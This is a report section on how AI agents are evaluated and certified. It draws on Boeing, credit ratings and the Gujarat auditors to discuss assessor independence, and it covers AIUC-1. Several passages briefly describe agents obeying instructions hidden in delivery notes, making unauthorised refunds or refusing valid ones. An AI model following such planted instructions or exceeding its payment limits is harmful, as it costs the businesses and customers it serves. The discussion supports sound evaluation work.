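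Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw any of them. Arena now marks the score of any version they release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This resembles the extra test on fresh complaints, but it removes all the inflation only if the old votes no longer count. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave three-fifths of the inflation, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points.

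### What vendors disclose about their agents

Selective reporting is harder to detect when vendors publish very little. For the latest AI Agent Index, which covers products available at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact. They found all eight only for Claude Code, and just one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. For business agents, 66 per cent of the entries were missing, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products.

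Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without comparable safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles and disclose evidence selectively. Perplexity's Comet browser was among the most autonomous products in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of the agent. Four agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way for a user to stop them.

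The lack of a public document doesn't prove that a company skipped a test. The researchers used public information and gave companies four weeks to correct it. Only 23 per cent responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The large developers disclose more. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covers attempts to bypass its safeguards, invented facts, fairness, and risks from cyberattacks and weapons. System cards can also include bad news, such as Anthropic's higher estimate of catastrophic risk in September 2026. Such an admission is easier to believe than a favourable score because the company had an obvious reason not to make it, but readers still can't tell what else the company found.

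### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on their behalf, an arrangement between self-certification and outside assessment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design, but it can delegate checks to selected employees of the manufacturer, called authorized representatives. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, and the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA had 1,500, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

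The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Some of Boeing's representatives had known about the dangers for years. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about this test, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees decided, with a representative's agreement, to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because presenting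 it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing kept the design that depended on a single sensor.

In March 2016 Boeing managers gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. According to Gates, the FAA's test pilots learned of it that summer, but other key staff still understood the system poorly.

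Boeing had the expertise that supporters of self-certification point to, and its employees asked some of the right questions. The answers didn't reach the FAA, often because no rule required anyone to pass them on. The House Committee acknowledged that some of these omissions broke no regulation or guidance. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one. An AI vendor has the same power if it decides for itself which updates to an agent are important enough to retest.

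Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The penalties were also too small to alarm the company. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases involving various aircraft, and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over the years when most of the violations occurred.

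The House report, written by Democratic staff, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it also includes facts in favour of delegation. The FAA had delegated for more than 50 years, other countries' regulators do the same, and only one passenger died on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. Flying can evidently be very safe under delegation, although pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. The FAA could also have refused to certify the 737 MAX, whereas nobody has to approve the returns vendor's declaration.

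Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing revised MCAS. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input. It also allows larger fines for unduly pressuring representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021 the FAA charged Boeing $5.4 million of the penalties deferred under the 2015 settlement. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general's website lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on how new technology enters existing aircraft models.

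### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will let most providers (roughly, vendors) of high-risk AI systems certify their own systems. The Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that handles furniture returns would not.

Annex VI describes the procedure, called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documents to decide whether the product meets the rules on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match those documents. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It must keep the documents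 for ten years and repeat the procedure after a substantial modification.

No outsider has to examine any of this before the product goes on sale. The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider must have an outside body assess the system unless it has fully applied recognised standards. AI inside products such as medical devices is assessed under the procedure for that product, which often involves an outside body.

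These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the deadline for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI inside other products is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the obligations apply.

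According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied on internal control and limited the role of existing certifiers, at least at first, because those certifiers had experience with product safety but not with this kind of risk. An inexperienced certifier might add months of delay and detect little. Providers are also still accountable for what they sign, because authorities can demand the documents and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

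Critics can reply that the system may have turned away thousands of suitable applicants before any outsider reads the documents. The provider shows them to authorities on request, but neither the employers who buy the agent nor the applicants it rejects have a general right to see them. Some of the rules are also vague. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so without a detailed standard each provider in effect decides for itself what level is enough.

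This makes the delay easier to defend, since a declaration means little until there is something definite to declare. But the standards will have to be demanding. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system that complies with a recognised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, so a weak standard would protect weak products. A provider can also avoid the procedure if it
 decides for itself, and documents, that its product falls under one of the exemptions from the high-risk category.

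### The allegations against Delve

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company has certified itself. Delve, a US start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits under standards such as SOC 2. The auditor is supposed to reach an independent conclusion.

In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that merely approved them. The writer drew on leaked material said to include hundreds of draft reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also describes allegations that some conclusions were written before the audit period ended, and that some reports called security controls effective without evidence that anyone had reviewed who had access to the systems.

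Delve denied the claims. It said independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that what its critic called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," the company wrote in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance.

In both accounts, outside firms approved the reports and Delve supplied clients with ready-made material. The accounts differ on what that material contained and whether the auditors did any real checking. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services, reports that Delve left the start-up programme Y Combinator. Delve's departure isn't evidence that the reports were false, and neither the anonymous accusation nor Delve's denial is a finding by a court or regulator.

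Templates can be legitimate. A blank form for recording a review of staff access saves time, but a form that already states that the review took place is false if it didn't. A draft report might contain a favourable conclusion that the auditor is expected to change if the evidence doesn't support it. It would help to know how often Delve's auditors changed such conclusions. If they never did, the reports were self-certification under an accountant's name. That would be worse than an open declaration by the vendor, because readers would not know to discount the reports.

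### When a vendor's own certificate is credible

A vendor's statement is most credible when a buyer can easily check it. If the returns vendor declares that its agent never pays more than £100, a shop can ask for a refund of £101 on a test account. The test won't rule out every way around the limit, but the vendor would be foolish to lie about something so easy to check.

Claims about average performance need more protection. The vendor can publish the tasks, settings and number of runs before testing, then report every result. Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena could enforce these rules because it sees every entry. A vendor testing on its own computers can run 27 tests and report one, so its promise to publish everything is convincing only if an outsider hosts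 the tests or keeps a record of them.

A vendor's testers also need to be free to report serious faults to someone outside the company. After Boeing, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether they can, and what happened to the last tester who did. Without that freedom, an excellent internal team may improve the product but does little to make the certificate believable.

How much evidence a buyer needs beyond the vendor's word depends on how much harm an error could do. A shop might reasonably accept the vendor's word for an agent that suggests polite replies, since an employee reads each one before sending it. It should want more evidence before letting an agent pay for sofas, especially about whether the agent would follow instructions hidden in delivery notes. A shop can't easily test for that, and a vendor that hasn't looked very hard can truthfully report finding no problem.

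## Who chooses and pays the assessor

A vendor can hire an outsider to assess its agent if buyers may not trust its own claims, but the outsider then usually depends on the vendor for the job. An assessor is independent if it is free from interests and pressures that could bias its findings. A buyer would want to know who selected the assessor, who pays it, who can end the relationship, what else it sells to the client, and what personal ties its staff have. An assessor can be independent in some of these ways and not in others.

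### How an honest finding bends

Letting vendors choose their assessors can distort what buyers see even when every assessor is honest, because assessors differ in strictness and all of them make mistakes. Suppose three assessors each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsound returns agent, and their mistakes are independent. If the vendor can get reports from all three and publish only the most favourable, its chance of getting a pass rises to 49 per cent, and the buyer never learns about the other two reports.

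Who pays the evaluator matters most when a result could reasonably be judged a pass or a failure. The evaluator who tested the returns agent found wrong payments in six of 50 hostile cases. In one of them, perhaps, the customer had sent a photograph of somebody else's broken chair, and the vendor argues that a human employee would have been fooled too. If the evaluator accepted two such arguments, each reasonable, the number of failures would fall from six to four. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A low fee can also make the assessment less reliable, because an evaluator who can't afford to run each case ten times may run it once.

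Paying in advance removes the pressure of this year's fee, but the evaluator may still hope for a contract next year. An evaluator who wants the vendor to come back can choose a gentler test or put bad results deep in the report, without falsifying anything.

If the assessor also sells advice to the vendor, a harsh finding may put far more money at risk than the testing fee. The assessor may also have to judge its own work. Testers whose colleagues designed the returns agent's refund limit are less likely to question whether the limit was a good idea.

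Personal ties include friendships, former jobs, shares and hopes of a future job. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that assessors who once worked for AI companies may own shares that they can't yet sell. More subtly, a tester who knows and respects the vendor's engineers may accept their account of how the agent works instead of checking it.

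### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors rely on these ratings, but the bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned pools of mortgages into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. When American house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many securities with top ratings lost much of their value.

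The agencies' statistical models were also poor, so the collapse doesn't by itself show that payment was to blame. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues come closer to showing this. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency did employ people who could produce better ratings.

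Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern is hard to explain by bad rating models alone.

Even after later reforms, issuers could still choose and pay their rating agencies. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay upfront, and the Dodd-Frank Act restricted what else agencies could sell to the companies they rated. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

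### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Years can pass before anyone knows if a bond rating was right. A pollution reading is easier to check, because someone else can measure the same chimney a few days later. Duflo and colleagues used such repeat measurements to test what happens when assessors no longer depend on the companies they assess.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors already had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit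 on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put a randomly chosen half of them under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
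2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

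Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants under that system as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the back-checks found levels above it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious.

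| | Plant hired its own auditor | Auditor assigned under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

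Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors, since much the same people reported differently when their incentives changed.

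Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent fall in emissions. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution alone was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system also influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

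Accurate reports mattered to the plants because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An AI company that faces no consequences for a bad finding has less reason to respond to a more truthful assessor.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received randomly assigned auditors, central payment at a higher rate and back-checks as a single package. The researchers have weaker evidence about two parts of it. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. However, the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so something else may have changed at the same time. There are also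 tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Back-checks alone are a weak incentive if plants can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Higher pay without back-checks leaves room for bribes, and an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package in a setting where a second measurement was cheap, but it doesn't show that a central fund would work by itself.

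### METR and the wish to be invited back

An assessor of AI systems can depend on AI companies even if it takes no money from them. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. But METR disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that it had a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because it worked with unreleased models and used the companies' products for free.

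The same report disclosed that METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR said that under its new conflict-of-interest policy, it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

Disclosing these ties is useful because readers can discount a favourable finding only if they know about them. But disclosure doesn't remove the ties, and readers still don't know how much to discount the finding.

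Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and she didn't name the evaluators, so it can't show how common the worry is. But Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, similarly write that developers take part in most assessments voluntarily, and that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model.

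METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online comment that she and many other researchers felt unable to criticize AI companies honestly beyond a small circle of trusted people. She listed confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power among the strongest reasons.

A company can also shape an assessment by choosing its subject. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities. thezvi considers all four assessors credible, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen them for leniency. But an accurate report on one training run could leave out the problems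 that METR most wanted to investigate.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture has more kinds of ties to Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. The evaluation agreement followed nine months later. Under it, staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they will have access comparable to an employee's, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

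Anthropic chose Accenture and is paying for its work directly. If Faculty reported that a Claude model was unsafe for businesses, the finding could hurt another part of Accenture that makes money by getting businesses to use Claude. Faculty's evaluators might know this even if their managers never mention it. According to NPR, neither company's press release about the evaluation acknowledged the potential conflict.

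On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The joint business group and 30,000 trained staff strongly suggest that Accenture does have significant business with Anthropic.

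Still, there is a case for the arrangement. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, and it knows how businesses use AI. Employee-level access might reveal problems that a more independent outsider would never see. The agreement isn't exclusive, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports, and Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would use its own money. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

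Accenture's business with other developers doesn't remove the conflict. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either company, but it still has a stake in businesses adopting AI from both.

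### Limits, waiting periods and bans

A limit on the share of revenue that can come from one client stops an assessor from depending too heavily on that client. Brundage and colleagues report that the limit in other fields is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that frontier AI has enough companies for this to work. A specialist whose only clients were the six companies in the White House Accord would get at least a sixth of its revenue (16.7 per cent) from the client that paid it most, which exceeds the 15 per cent limit. It could look for clients outside frontier AI, or the limit could be higher.

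Accenture would easily pass a revenue limit despite its commercial ties, because its yearly revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars. METR would pass too, because it receives no fees from AI companies, though it needs their cooperation. A revenue limit would therefore exclude small specialists that depend on fees without addressing either of the conflicts described above.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a company and its assessor. An evaluator who can't join Anthropic for two years has less reason to impress it now. But a long wait could exclude many of the people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such tie. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. These rules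 have limits, since friendships can outlast a waiting period and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice.

A ban on consulting would address the Accenture problem directly by forcing such a firm to choose between assessing Anthropic and selling services built on its models. The best-known warning about this conflict is Enron's auditor, which earned millions from the company in consulting fees. The drawback of a ban is that the firms with the most practical experience of AI in business might choose to sell services, since that is probably the larger market. A ban would also have to cover the whole corporate group, or a firm could move its evaluators into a subsidiary.

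Under all of these rules, the vendor still chooses the assessor. Gujarat had such a rule, which limited auditors to three years at the same plant, but its auditors still filed false reports. A plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

### Other ways to pay and choose

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. The non-profit would select and pay the assessors, rotate them among companies, and give them a protected way to report interference.

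A company could then no longer punish an assessor by withholding the next contract. But the industry would still supply the money, and its members may share an interest in lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, so the assessors' independence would depend largely on who appointed the fund's managers and whether a company could stop paying after a bad report. The fund also would not automatically solve the problem of access.

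Donations avoid company money altogether, as METR has shown, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small for the field as a whole. Unlike METR, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in more established industries. Both positions are reasonable, because refusing fees removes one conflict of interest but may keep the field too small to assess everyone who needs it.

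Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if it underestimates the risk, so Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for accurate assessments. However, this incentive only applies to losses up to the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most £1 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the agent causes £1 million of damage or £50 million. Vendors might also shop among insurers, as issuers did among rating agencies, for the one whose assessors ask the fewest questions. An insurer that also helps to write the standard, as AIUC does with AIUC-1, has further interests.

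A regulator can pay assessors from taxes or a compulsory levy and can make companies cooperate, which no private fund can do. This would protect assessors from company pressure better than any other source of money, but it would expose them to political pressure, since a government may want its own AI industry to look safe or may dislike what the assessors believe. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on any of these payment models and recommend none of them yet. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

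Random assignment stops vendors from picking lenient assessors. If two of ten assessors are lenient, a vendor that chooses freely can always hire one of them, but a vendor assigned one at random gets a lenient assessor only 20 per cent of the time. Assessors also have less reason to become lenient, because leniency no longer attracts customers.

Frontier AI may have too few assessors to assign them by lottery. It would make no sense to send biologists to examine an agent's honesty, so each lottery would have to stay within one speciality, which may have only two or three competent organisations. It would be better to start with ordinary business agents, because many more firms can test whether an agent pays the right refund. A scheme modelled on Gujarat would also need a decent fixed fee and a second assessor to repeat some of the tests, with enough runs to tell a careless assessor from an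 agent that behaves differently each time.

### Ties and competence in a small field

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave the field with too few qualified assessors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. He has worked in nuclear safety as well as on AI evaluations for the British government.

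An assessor with ties to the developer can tell readers more than an independent one. Suppose an agent has 100 serious faults. A former employee of the developer finds 80 and, out of loyalty, plays down ten, so readers learn about 70. An outsider finds 40 and reports them all. Readers learn more from the former employee, unless the ten missing faults are the ones that would have stopped the release. Loyalty is most likely to make an assessor play down faults like those, because reporting them would hurt the developer most.

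The Gujarat experiment offers some support for Bloomfield's position, since the regulator got more honest reports without replacing its auditors. The experiment didn't test the effect of friendships or former jobs, but it suggests that changing how assessors are chosen and paid could help a good deal without excluding experienced people. A shortage of experts may justify employing someone with friends at Anthropic, but it doesn't justify having Anthropic choose and pay them.

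### A shared outlook

Some critics think evaluators' beliefs are too similar. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Those ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to President Trump, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The Straits Times reports that he and others have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

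The criticism combines two possible biases. People who expect AI to be catastrophic may read an ambiguous test as a sign of danger, and so be too harsh on every developer. They may also trust a company whose leaders share their fears, and so be too lenient with it. METR refuses company money, but this doesn't address either bias. Relying on donors may make the first one worse, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to pay for research on its dangers.

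But a shared belief is weak evidence that a particular finding is wrong. People who fear a technology have more reason than others to study how it fails. Sacks's charge of "pseudoscience" is about methods, so critics can test it by examining those methods. They could check whether METR's tests count harmless behaviour as dangerous, or whether METR judges Anthropic more leniently than its rivals on the same evidence.

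Giving several assessors access to the same model would make both biases easier to detect, provided the assessors don't all think alike. In their letter, the researchers ask companies to give access to more than one evaluation group, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. If a group that fears AI gets the same result as one that doesn't, their outlook is unlikely to explain it. If the groups disagree, readers at least know which tests to examine.

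## A certificate for AI agents: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It is the best-known standard under which a vendor can get an individual agent certified. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Vendors choose their own auditors under AIUC-1, much as bond issuers chose their rating agencies before 2008. AIUC's founders argue that, unlike the rating agencies, they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if an agent it has certified and insured causes damage.

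### How an agent gets its certificate

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 contains 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), sets them out alongside advice for banks. Each requirement includes measures that a vendor should take, and most also include optional ones. For example, to prevent unsafe tool calls, a vendor should restrict the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions, and may also require a person to approve sensitive actions.

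Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an account by the first audit firm that AIUC approved, puts the usual time for certification at four to eight weeks. If the returns vendor applied, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The vendor decides which agent to submit. A vendor with several agents would normally start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it fill any gaps.
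3. AIUC runs thousands of hostile scenarios against the agent, looking for leaked data, invented facts, harmful replies and unauthorised tool calls.
4. An audit firm from AIUC's approved list examines the agent's code, settings and logs, along with the vendor's policies, and writes a report.
5. AIUC reviews the report and its own test results, and decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months, and the vendor needs a new audit after a year.

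AIUC decides which firms may audit. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) received provisional approval in the summer of 2026 and full approval in November, after AIUC had observed it auditing Cresta, which makes AI agents for customer service. The British standards organisation BSI also offers AIUC-1 audits.

AIUC uses the example of an unauthorised refund to explain how the evidence fits together. The auditor looks at the settings that limit the agent's tools and payments, and at records of the calls it has made. Separately, a tester tries to make the agent exceed those limits. Testing may show that a cap fails in use even though it looks correct in the settings, and an auditor reading the code may notice a way around the cap that thousands of test messages did not reveal.

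### What a buyer can learn from it

The vendor holds the certificate, which covers a specific product for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a customer service AI company that has one. The accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its own agents and lists Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes secure computing, added AIUC-1 to its STAR registry, where buyers can look up certified vendors.

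Test results are harder to find. The vendor receives a report of about 100 pages, according to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with AIUC and Schellman. A shop would have to ask the vendor for it. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, mentioned thousands of hostile scenarios when it announced its certificate, but did not say how many its agents had failed.

The failure rate matters because the requirements for outside testing don't set a maximum. Vendors must have the agent tested every quarter, record the results and follow up on problems. AIUC may well apply a threshold when it decides whether to certify an agent, but a shop can't learn from the certificate alone whether the agent failed one hostile test in 10,000 or one in 50. The most useful failure rate would come from scenarios that the vendor hadn't already used to fix the agent.

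AIUC-1 certification also gives little evidence of whether an agent is good at its job. The outside tests cover hostile inputs, harmful replies, replies outside the agent's remit, invented facts, unsafe tool calls, and any other risks the vendor has listed. A returns agent that politely refused every valid refund might pass them all, unless the vendor had listed wrongful refusals as a risk. The furniture retailer would still need to test the agent on its 200 old complaints.

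The vendor's control over the scope creates another gap. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC has since proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. But even a good definition wouldn't stop the returns vendor from certifying a simple version of its agent and selling shops a version that can also read customers' emails. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

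AIUC has been inconsistent about what the certificate means. It rightly told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set up the product properly. But in Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

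### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Before AIUC-1, a vendor that wanted outside evidence about its AI often turned to ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, neither of which tests how an agent behaves. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier assesses an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), a certifier's contract with its clients, states that the certificate does not guarantee the safety or performance of any specific AI system. The returns vendor could have an exemplary procedure for approving updates and still approve an agent that follows instructions hidden in delivery notes.

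A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's report, not a certificate. The accountant might check that only three employees can change the refund limit. This restriction makes it harder for staff to tamper with the limit, but checking it doesn't show whether a customer can talk the agent into ignoring the limit.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent | An organisation's system for managing AI | An organisation's controls over its systems and data |
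| Main evidence | Hostile tests, code, settings, logs and policies | Policies, procedures and records of their use | Design of the controls and, in a Type 2 report, how they worked over a period |
| Result | Certificate | Certificate | Accountant's report |
| Period | 12 months, with tests every quarter | Usually three years, with yearly checks | A past date or period |

The three-year cycle described in Sprinto's *Certification Frequency* is reasonable for procedures that change slowly, but would be far too long for test results on an agent. However, AIUC's tests show little about how carefully the vendor will handle its next update, and a good management system helps with that. Zeltser therefore suggests checking whether a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate also has ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

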